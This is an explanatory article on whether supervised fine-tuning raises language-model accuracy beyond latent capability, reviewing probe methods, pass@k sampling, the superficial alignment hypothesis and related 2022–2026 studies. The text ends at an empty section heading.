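# Whether supervised fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy beyond its latent capability

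## What the question means: output accuracy, latent capability and the ceiling

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first, pretraining, uses most of the data and computing power. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts each next token in a vast body of text fairly well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it answers questions unevenly.

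Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model on example inputs paired with desired outputs, such as questions with correct answers or problems with worked solutions. It usually raises the share of questions the model answers correctly. The training may only bring out answers that the base model (the model before this fine-tuning) already held, which researchers call elicitation, or it may add something the model lacked. The dispute is over whether elicitation accounts for the whole gain or whether SFT can raise accuracy past the level already latent in the base model.

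### How supervised fine-tuning works

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective. The dataset holds pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and a desired output $y$ that is $T$ tokens long. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make a loss, the negative log-likelihood, small on average over all the pairs. For a single pair the loss is:

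$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The term $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gives the $t$-th token of the desired output, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that output. A desired token adds about 2.3 to the loss if its probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 if its probability is 0.9. The optimiser processes the examples in small batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to lower the loss. One pass through the fine-tuning dataset is an epoch, and most runs last several epochs.

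Under this formula, an update lowers the loss whether it leads the network to use a fact it already stores or to store the fact for the first time. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT and pretraining share the same optimisation dynamics and differ critically in the scale of the data. If that is right, the method does not rule out new knowledge, and the open question is how much a comparatively tiny dataset can add.

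In SFT for reasoning, the desired output is a long chain of worked steps ending in the answer, and the loss covers the steps too. Yu and colleagues describe such training as a foundation for "eliciting and enhancing" reasoning, a phrase that covers both sides of the dispute. SFT is often only the first stage after pretraining. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it commonly precedes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using people's judgements of its answers.

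### What a model outputs and what it holds

Output accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in what it writes or selects. It can understate the model's latent capability. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Sydney a probability of 0.45 and Canberra 0.40. A program that always takes the most probable answer will print Sydney, which is marked wrong, even though a very small change to the model's parameters would change the output to Canberra.

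Latent capability is what a model can be shown, by a stated measure, to know or be able to do, whether or not its ordinary output shows it. One measure uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read an answer from the model's internal activations. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The measure must be stated because different measures can disagree about the same model and the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found questions on which a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 samples.

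The starting ceiling is latent capability measured on the base model. The updated ceiling is the same measurement repeated on the fine-tuned model. If the method is a probe, repeating it means fitting a new probe to the new activations, since fine-tuning may have changed how the network encodes the answer and the old probe could miss it. "Ceiling" is a convenient name, but it suggests that output accuracy cannot rise above the measured figure, which is the claim in dispute.

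### Three questions about the ceiling

People often ask whether SFT "adds capability" without separating three questions: whether output accuracy rises towards the starting ceiling, whether it passes that ceiling, and whether fine-tuning moves the ceiling itself. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the answers can differ. In the example, none of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data.

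| Invented example | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | 40% | 75% |
| Probe accuracy | 70% (starting ceiling) | 85% (updated ceiling, probe refitted) |

Fine-tuning raises output accuracy from 40% to 75%, above the starting ceiling of 70%, but it also raises the ceiling to 85%. The fine-tuned model's output is therefore still ten points less accurate than a probe fitted to the same model. Two researchers can publish accurate reports that seem contradictory if they fit their probes at different times. One who fits a probe only after training will compare 75% with 85% and report that the model has latent capability that its output doesn't show, while a researcher with only a pre-training probe will compare 75% with 70% and report that SFT raised accuracy beyond the model's latent capability.

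Other outcomes are possible. If output accuracy had risen to 65% with the refitted probe still at 70%, elicitation would be enough to explain the result. If output accuracy had risen to 65% and the refitted probe to 85%, the ceiling would have moved even though output accuracy never reached the old one. An output accuracy of 75% with the refitted probe still at 70% would be odd. A model must in some sense be able to do whatever it outputs, so a sound measure of latent capability should never fall below output accuracy on the same model and the same questions. If output accuracy rises above the starting ceiling, the updated ceiling should therefore be higher too. Researchers who found otherwise would have good reason to suspect that their probe misses some of the model's capability, and to distrust the starting figure of 70% as well.

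Average accuracy can hide gains on individual questions. For example, a probe of the base model might get 70 of 100 questions right, and the fine-tuned model might then answer 65 correctly, including ten that the probe missed. The fine-tuned model's average is below the starting ceiling, but on those ten questions its output goes beyond what the probe found. Only a question-by-question comparison would show this. With 100 questions, the standard error on a score of 75% is also more than four points, so a five-point lead over the ceiling would be weak evidence that the model had exceeded it.

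### Trained items and held-out items

Trained items are questions that were in the fine-tuning data, and held-out items are questions that were not. Accuracy on trained items can rise because the model has memorised the answers, which does not help it on held-out items. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) works through the extreme case, in which every label is random. A model can memorise such a training set, but its loss on new examples stays at chance level because there was no pattern to learn.

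Real facts can behave similarly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match medical terms with their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary in which "ataxia" has the code HP:0001251. The model's accuracy on 800 pairs rose from 2.8% to 71.9% over 20 epochs of training on all of them. For a second vocabulary, the Gene Ontology, they trained on 400 pairs and withheld another 400. Of the 379 withheld pairs the model initially got wrong, it got only 5.8% right at any point in the 20 epochs. The two percentages come from different vocabularies, so the exact gap between them means little, but one would expect much less improvement on withheld pairs because the code for one term gives almost no clue to the code for another.

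The gain on trained items is real. The model can now give several hundred codes that it could not give before, so if the purpose was to store those codes, the training largely worked. But the gain shows only that SFT can write answers into the parameters. It is little evidence that SFT makes a model better at questions whose answers were not in the training data, and most claims about capability concern that kind of improvement. A probe used to estimate the ceiling could also memorise the questions it was fitted on, so its score counts only on questions it did not see.

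Mehri and Schütze (2026) show in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that accuracy on trained items reveals little about accuracy on held-out ones. They took relations that a model already knew, such as which continent a place belongs to, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on some places, without telling it the rule, and tested it on others. If a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris draws on what it knows about continents, it should also answer "crab" for Munich. All eleven models reached 100% accuracy on the trained items across 70 relations. Accuracy on held-out items varied with the relation, and it was higher where a probe could more easily read the original relation from the base model.

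The crab example also shows why a right answer on a held-out item does not by itself prove that fine-tuning raised accuracy beyond latent capability. The model already encoded Munich's continent, and only the link between Europe and "crab" was new. Whether the result exceeds the starting ceiling depends on how that ceiling is measured. A probe trained on the animal labels would do as well on the base model as one trained on the continents, because only the class names differ, so it would give a high ceiling. Sampled answers from the base model would match the animal labels only by chance, so they would give a very low one. The same fine-tuned model could then easily exceed the sampling ceiling and fall short of the probe ceiling.

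### The superficial alignment hypothesis

By January 2022, people were already suggesting that fine-tuning mostly brings out capabilities a model already has. That month, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences. OpenAI wrote that this fine-tuning had limited ability to teach the model anything new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and that one could think of it as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

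Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with its users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from online communities and wrote or picked the other 250 by hand. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The judges also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

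The result is good evidence about where such a model's breadth comes from, because the whole training set, at about 750,000 tokens, was far too small to contain what the model needed for 300 varied prompts. It is weaker evidence about a ceiling. The judges rated which response they preferred rather than which was accurate, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure the base model's latent capability, so there was no baseline for the fine-tuned model to match or exceed. An experiment with 1,000 examples in a uniform style also can't show what a large set aimed at one skill would do. Later critics raised similar points. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, judged the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*,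 object that its central terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", were never precisely defined.

### Why the answer matters

Governments and developers rely on tests of what a model can do when they decide whether it is safe to release. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the capability or that it has the capability but does not show it, and Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cases can look identical from the output alone. The risks differ considerably because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little data and computing power, whereas teaching an absent one takes more information. *Bits That Count* measured this information across several families of models and found that a single training example was sometimes enough to elicit a latent capability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The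 Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

An evaluator might respond by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task and treating the new score as the most it can do. But a high score may overstate the model's latent capability at release if SFT can teach as well as elicit, and a low score may understate it if SFT falls short of the ceiling.

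The same uncertainty affects how a developer should spend its budget. Suppose the invented model, with an output accuracy of 40% and a starting ceiling of 70%, has to reach 90% for a product. If SFT can only elicit latent capability, a modest set of well-chosen examples will recover most of the 30-point gap, and the developer should then spend on a stronger base model or another kind of training. If SFT can raise the ceiling, more examples may be worth paying for, and the developer has to find out which kinds raise accuracy on questions outside the training set.

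## Reading latent capability from internal activations

Most large language models today are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes an updated list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into one score, or logit, for each token it could write next. A probe uses the activations at one layer and bypasses the later steps, so it can succeed on a question that the model gets wrong.

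### Fitting a probe and computing the gap

Suppose researchers want to probe a model on yes/no questions whose answers they know. They split the questions into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and then take five steps:

1. They run the model on every question, with its parameters fixed, and save the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt. At that point the model has processed the whole question but has not begun to answer.
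2. For each layer, they fit a logistic classifier to the training questions.
3. They choose the layer whose classifier is most accurate on the validation questions.
4. They run that classifier on the test questions, which gives the probe accuracy.
5. They have the model answer the same test questions in the ordinary way and subtract its accuracy from the probe's.

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. With activations $h$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$, it computes:

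$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$. For a question with several options, the classifier has a set of weights for each option and picks the option with the highest score. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the gap as

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\ell^*) - \text{Acc}_{\text{out}}$$

where $\ell^*$ is the chosen layer. The separate validation set matters because a model may have dozens of layers, and the best of dozens of noisy scores will usually flatter the probe. Researchers who chose the layer on the test questions would overstate the gap.

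Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used this procedure to test whether activations show what a user's request calls for. One probe predicted whether the request needs outside information, another whether it needs calculation or other processing, and a third whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. They fitted the probes on 1,600 requests, chose the layer for each probe using 160, and tested on 920. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers for the three properties were 14, 7 and 16, and all three predictions were right for 94.0% of the test requests. The model did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words.

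### Gaps on multiple-choice and causal questions

The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, fitted probes to two models on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions. Five of the sets show the range:

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B: output accuracy | Gap (points) | Qwen 2.5 7B: output accuracy | Gap (points) |
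|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| MMLU (social science exams) | 74.0% | −0.6 | 78.8% | +0.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |

If these probes measured the starting ceiling correctly and SFT could only elicit latent capability, fine-tuning would add about 20 points on TruthfulQA and almost nothing on the science and social science exams, where the probes found almost no unused capability.

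The largest gap, 29 points, is on BBQ. In about half of BBQ's questions the text doesn't settle the answer, and the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of these cases, depending on the kind of stereotype, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a tendency to give definite answers overrides what the model encodes. But the probes were trained on BBQ's own labels, which reward caution, so part of the gap may come from the probes learning how often to abstain, not from knowledge about particular questions.

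Park and colleagues also altered the model's activations as it ran, so that the part that predicts the model's choice agreed with the part the probe uses to read the right answer. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. The later layers can evidently turn what the probe reads into an answer. However, the alteration uses weights fitted to labelled questions, so it adds some information from outside the model.

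Ding and Zhang designed a test that limited how much the probe's training labels could help it. They used 80 questions from CLadder, a collection of causal puzzles, in which a short story contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted the probe and chose the layer using only questions where the story and common sense agree, so a probe that had merely learned common sense would have failed on these 80. Across eight models, the probes were at least 96.9% accurate, while the models' own yes/no answers were between 35.0% and 52.5% accurate. The gap was about as wide at 72 billion parameters as at half a billion.

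The size of this gap depends on the answer format. Ding and Zhang compared formats on the 7B Qwen model, which scored 0.263 when asked directly whether one thing caused another and 0.988 when choosing between two options, A and B, with opposite causal directions. In the second format, the output is about as good as the probe, so there is hardly any latent capability left to find. Any report of output accuracy therefore needs to state the answer format.

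The probe's accuracy also depended on wording. When Ding and Zhang fitted a probe on one of five phrasings and applied it to the others, it was only 67.2% accurate on average. On another set of causal questions, a probe at layer 24 was 84% to 91% accurate, but one at layer 16 was only 51% to 61% accurate. Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the original label partly overlaps with the format of the question. A probe that is 97% accurate for one phrasing and one layer could therefore be much less accurate on causal questions in general.

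### *Inside-Out*: ranking answers to open questions

An open question, such as who wrote a certain book, has no fixed list of options for a probe to choose from. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues instead gave the probe a question together with a candidate answer and had it estimate the probability that the candidate was correct. They then asked how often a correct candidate scores higher than an incorrect one. If $C$ is the set of correct candidates, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ the scoring method, the knowledge score for a question $q$ is:

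$$K_q = \frac{1}{|C| \times |W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}[S(q,c) > S(q,w)]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the correct candidate in a pair ranks above the wrong one, and 0 otherwise, including for ties. $K = 1$ means every correct candidate ranks above every wrong one. Random scoring gives $K = 0.5$ on average, so $K$ and accuracy are on different scales, and one cannot be subtracted from the other.

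One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The right answer is Volvo Buses, since the Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how three methods scored six candidate answers in Gemma 2 9B. The first method's score is the probability that the model will generate the candidate. The second's is the probability that the model will answer "true" when shown the candidate and asked whether it is correct.

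| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of "true" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Score $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two correct candidates, Volvo and Volvo Buses, and the four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks three pairs correctly, with Volvo above every wrong candidate except BMW and Volvo Buses above none. The probability of "true" ranks five correctly, with Volvo Buses above three wrong candidates and Volvo above two, and it ties Volvo Buses with BMW Group. The probe ranks all eight correctly, but it gives both correct candidates a probability below 0.5, so it would reject them if used as a yes/no classifier.

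The full study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used a second model to grade them. They added the reference answer whenever it was missing from the sample.

They fitted the probe on 2,000 other questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test facts. They used only questions where the model's most probable answer was right, and paired that answer with a wrong one the model had also produced. If the right answers had all come from questions the model could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't, the probe might have learned to detect which questions the model could answer, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

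The probe's average $K$ was higher than that of every method based on the model's output probabilities, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between a $K$ of 0.50 and one of 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The probability of "true" was always the best of the output-based methods, and it did particularly well in Llama, which can verify many of the answers it fails to generate.

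For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. That share fell to 7.2% when the model's probability of generating the reference answer also had to be below 0.01. Latent capability on these questions would be zero if measured by sampling and at the maximum if measured by the probe.

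Gekhman and colleagues also converted the rankings into accuracy, which is easier to compare with the effect of fine-tuning. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last figure is the study's closest estimate of a ceiling on accuracy before fine-tuning, but it measures recognition of a supplied answer, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to produce the answer unaided.

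The study's limits affect its exact figures more than its main finding. It used one phrasing per question and tested no model above nine billion parameters. A single marking error can also make a perfect ranking imperfect, or the reverse, although the marking model's judgments matched human checks more than 99% of the time.

### Why a probe can read too high

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels and not from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them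 right only by memorising the tag for each word. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, limited to 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The second probe is a small neural network. It is almost exactly as accurate as the linear one on real parts of speech, but it can memorise nearly any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang point out that, with enough capacity and data, a probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. On a factual question, a probe of unlimited capacity could identify the question and look up the answer in its own table, so it would score 100% even if the fact was absent from the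 model's training data. A probe's accuracy can therefore serve as a ceiling only if the researchers limit the probe, and the ceiling then depends partly on the limit they choose.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because a high score on one can reflect information in the activations as well as memorisation by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that activations encode which word the model is processing, and the control task's random tags depend only on that word.

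Comparing a probe with a control probe is still worthwhile. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects had the right label among its top ten in 82% to 88% of cases across six models, but the control probe did so in 88% to 99%, so the first result is not convincing. Ding and Zhang ran a similar check with shuffled labels, and their control probe was 30 to 36 points less accurate than the real one.

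A probe gains nothing from memorising words or names when the test questions concern people and books absent from its training set, as in *Inside-Out*. It can still use other shortcuts. If wrong answers tend to be shorter than right ones, for instance, a probe that detects length will seem to detect truth. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then used ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4B model, these features reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, against 0.818 for a probe of the activations. (AUC is the chance that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues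 (2026) found a much smaller difference, in the probe's favour. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.81 when predicting whether long mathematical solutions ended in the right answer, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text.

Another way to test for shortcuts is to probe a different model's activations. If a probe of model B predicts whether model A will be right, it is probably detecting something that isn't specific to model A, such as the difficulty of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that in mathematics, a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations were better predictors in all nine comparisons. The factual results in this field are therefore better supported than the mathematical ones.

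Probes can also fail on the questions that matter for estimating the ceiling on a model's accuracy. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a probe for valid reasoning was accurate on validation data that resembled its training data but fell to chance or below on cases the model had misjudged. A probe could average 90% accuracy and still fail on such cases if they were rare.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it to produce its answers. This is true even of a well-controlled probe. Ding and Zhang got mixed results when they tested for use. Deleting the direction in the activations that separates the two causal answers removed 96% of the difference between the 7B Qwen model's predictions for paired questions, while deleting a random direction removed almost none. But pushing the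 activations along the first direction changed the accuracy of the model's answers by at most 2.5 points. Whether the model already uses the information matters less for fine-tuning, because training could teach it to do so, but a high probe score doesn't guarantee that a little training will be enough.

### Why a probe can read too low

A linear probe can detect only information that a weighted sum of activations reveals. Suppose two activations can each be +1 or −1, and the right answer is "yes" when they match. The pair determines the answer, but no weighted sum with a single threshold gets more than three of the four combinations right. A small neural network could learn the rule easily.

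How often this happens in real models is less clear. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on two datasets about students' misconceptions and the concepts behind questions. With 565 examples, the network was worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, it was better in all 12, though by no more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger probe needs more data to show an advantage, so the result with 565 examples doesn't prove that the information is linear. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found a bigger effect on some tasks. A small network could decode the answer from the model's activations in five of the ten cases where the model's own output weights could not.

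A probe's reading is most clearly too low when the probe does worse than the model it comes from. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer of one model answered 43.76% of 14,042 MMLU exam questions correctly, while the model itself answered 44.72%. In Park and colleagues' study, the probe also scored slightly below the model on two of the 11 question sets. These differences are about a percentage point or less, but they show that a fitted probe does not set an upper limit even for the model before fine-tuning. The probe has only a few thousand labels from which to learn what the model's output layers learned from far more text during pretraining.

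A probe at the last token of the prompt also misses anything the model would work out while writing. On GSM8K, the 7B Qwen model in Park and colleagues' study chose the right option 47.8% of the time, and the probe reached 50.3%. When the same model could write a free-form answer to the arithmetic problems, it scored 91.6%. The two tests differ in format and marking, but that alone can't explain a 41-point gap, most of which probably comes from written working. Someone who took 50.3% as the ceiling and then fine-tuned the model to show its steps would see accuracy rise far above it, even though the base model could already solve most of the problems.

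### What the output scores already contain

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use information theory to show that a positive gap does not imply that the right answer gets lost somewhere between the activations and the output. Let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the activations from which the model computes its logits, $S$ the logits of the candidate answers and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest logit. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid R)$ measures how uncertain an ideal observer who sees $R$ would still be about $Z$. It is 0 bits if $R$ settles the answer and 1 bit if the answer remains as open as a fair coin toss.

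The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$. A calculation can discard information about $Z$ but cannot add any, so the uncertainty can only stay the same or grow:

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \quad \text{and} \quad H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

The output layer might lose information in the first step, from $R$ to $S$. The second step, from $S$ to $\hat{Z}$, reduces the candidate logits to a single choice. Comparing a probe with the model's answers covers both steps at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

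Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two equally common answers, 0 and 1. The activations $R$ equal the right answer $Z$, and the two logits are $S = (0, Z - 2)$.

| Right answer $Z$ | Logits for answers 0 and 1 | Model's output | Probe of $R$ | Decoder of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |

Suppose a model chooses between the answers 0 and 1, each of which is correct half the time. Its logit for answer 0 is always 0, and its logit for answer 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when the correct answer is 1. The model therefore always answers 0 and is right half the time. A probe of its activations is always right, which gives a gap of 50 points, but a classifier that sees only the logits is always right as well. The correct answer has 0 bits of entropy given either the activations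 or the logits, and 1 bit given only the model's answer. Adding 1.5 to the logit for answer 1 would make the model correct every time.

Villuri and colleagues found a real model that behaves much like this. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe reached 89.8% on the same conclusions. The model's logit for "yes" was always higher than its logit for "no", but the gap was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887 against the probe's 0.964. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as "yes" only if the gap exceeded a single threshold fitted on other arguments, accuracy rose to 81.0%, closing 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 81.4%.

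In the 8B version of the model, the AUC was 0.980 for the logits and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. The evidence is good for yes/no questions like theirs, and it implies that the first gains from SFT on such a task may come only from correcting the decision threshold.

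This explanation fits *Inside-Out* less well. The score $K$ compares candidates for the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change the ranking, so a bad threshold cannot produce the 40% gap. However, the probabilities that Gekhman and colleagues tested may not capture everything in the logits.

Testing whether the logits lack information that the activations contain requires fitting a decoder to each and comparing the two on the same questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, which has public checkpoints from many points in pretraining. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text and asked which task belonged to one of the names. There were 25 possible tasks, and the test prompts used different wording from the training prompts. On the prompts that the model got wrong, the researchers measured each decoder's log loss,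 which is lower when the decoder gives the right answer a higher probability.

For the last copy, on 193 wrong answers, the logit decoder's log loss was 0.007 lower than the activation decoder's (95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher), so no advantage was detected for the activations. Over all 250 test prompts, the activation decoder's log loss was 0.096 lower, but that interval also included zero.

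The test can't show much about where information gets lost, because neither decoder did much better than guessing on the model's errors. The decoder of the activations was right 14.0% of the time and the decoder of the logits 18.1%, while a guess among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time.

With an earlier copy of the model, the decoder of the logits did far better than the decoder of the activations, by 1.811. The logits are a function of the activations, so an ideal decoder of the activations could never do worse than one of the logits. The fitted decoder of the activations must have fallen well short of the ideal, perhaps because it had only 20 training examples for each possible task. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge this limit and present the comparison as exploratory.

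In a second experiment, they found larger effects in the same direction. Six models had to track the value of a variable through short Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present. The probe did not beat the model's logits for any of the six models.

The inequality applies to one fixed set of parameters. SFT changes the parameters that produce $R$, so the fine-tuned model has different activations, and the inequality does not prevent them from carrying information about $Z$ that the old ones lacked. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked an OLMo-2 model through SFT and found that probe accuracy rose. A probe of the base model can help predict the results of fine-tuning, but information theory does not make the probe's accuracy an upper limit on what fine-tuning can achieve.

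## Measuring latent capability by sampling and light training

Researchers can also estimate latent capability without fitting a probe. They can sample many answers to each question and check whether any is right, or train the model very slightly and see how far its output accuracy rises. In both cases the model writes the answers itself, so they can't have come from a classifier. But more sampling or training usually gives a higher estimate, so researchers have to decide where to stop.

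### Sampling many answers

A model that picks its tokens at random, in line with their probabilities, can answer the same question differently each time. Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled answer is correct. If the samples are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them are wrong is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one right answer is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Chance that one sample is right | pass@50 | pass@1,000 |
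|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 10% |

With 50 samples from the base model, a researcher would probably find the right answer to the first question but miss the second. If SFT then teaches the model to answer both correctly every time, the second answer would probably count as beyond the base model's latent capability by the 50-sample measure. With 10,000 samples, the researcher would almost certainly have found that answer before training.

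No value of $k$ is the natural choice. A 95% chance of seeing a right answer takes about $3/p$ samples, which is 150 for the first question and 3,000 for the second. Unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens, the model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so pass@k approaches 100% on every question as $k$ grows. A ceiling measured by sampling therefore doesn't rule out any level of accuracy unless $k$ is specified.

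Pass@k also depends on how a model's correct answers are spread across questions. Suppose two models each get 10% of single samples right. The first has a 10% chance on every question, while the second always gets one question in ten right and never gets the others. Pass@50 is then 99.5% for the first model and 10% for the second. SFT could greatly raise the first model's accuracy just by making it choose the right answer more consistently. To see this difference, a researcher has to calculate pass@k for each question and then average the results.

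Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so all the samples are identical and pass@k equals ordinary accuracy. At temperature one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model that ranks Sydney first but gives Canberra a probability of 0.40 has a 99.4% chance of naming Canberra at least once in ten samples.

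Guessing can badly inflate pass@k. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time, so pass@k is almost useless for multiple-choice tests. Even when every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include the right one 63% of the time. Pass@k is more convincing for tasks such as programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests.

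Finally, pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the $k$ samples is right, even if nothing could identify which one. In *Inside-Out*, even a probe picked a right answer for only about half of the questions that had one among their 1,000 samples. A fine-tuned model has to give the right answer on its first try, so pass@k is a generous ceiling when $k$ is large. A model that stays below it may still have learned a good deal about which of its answers to prefer.

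### Training a handful of parameters

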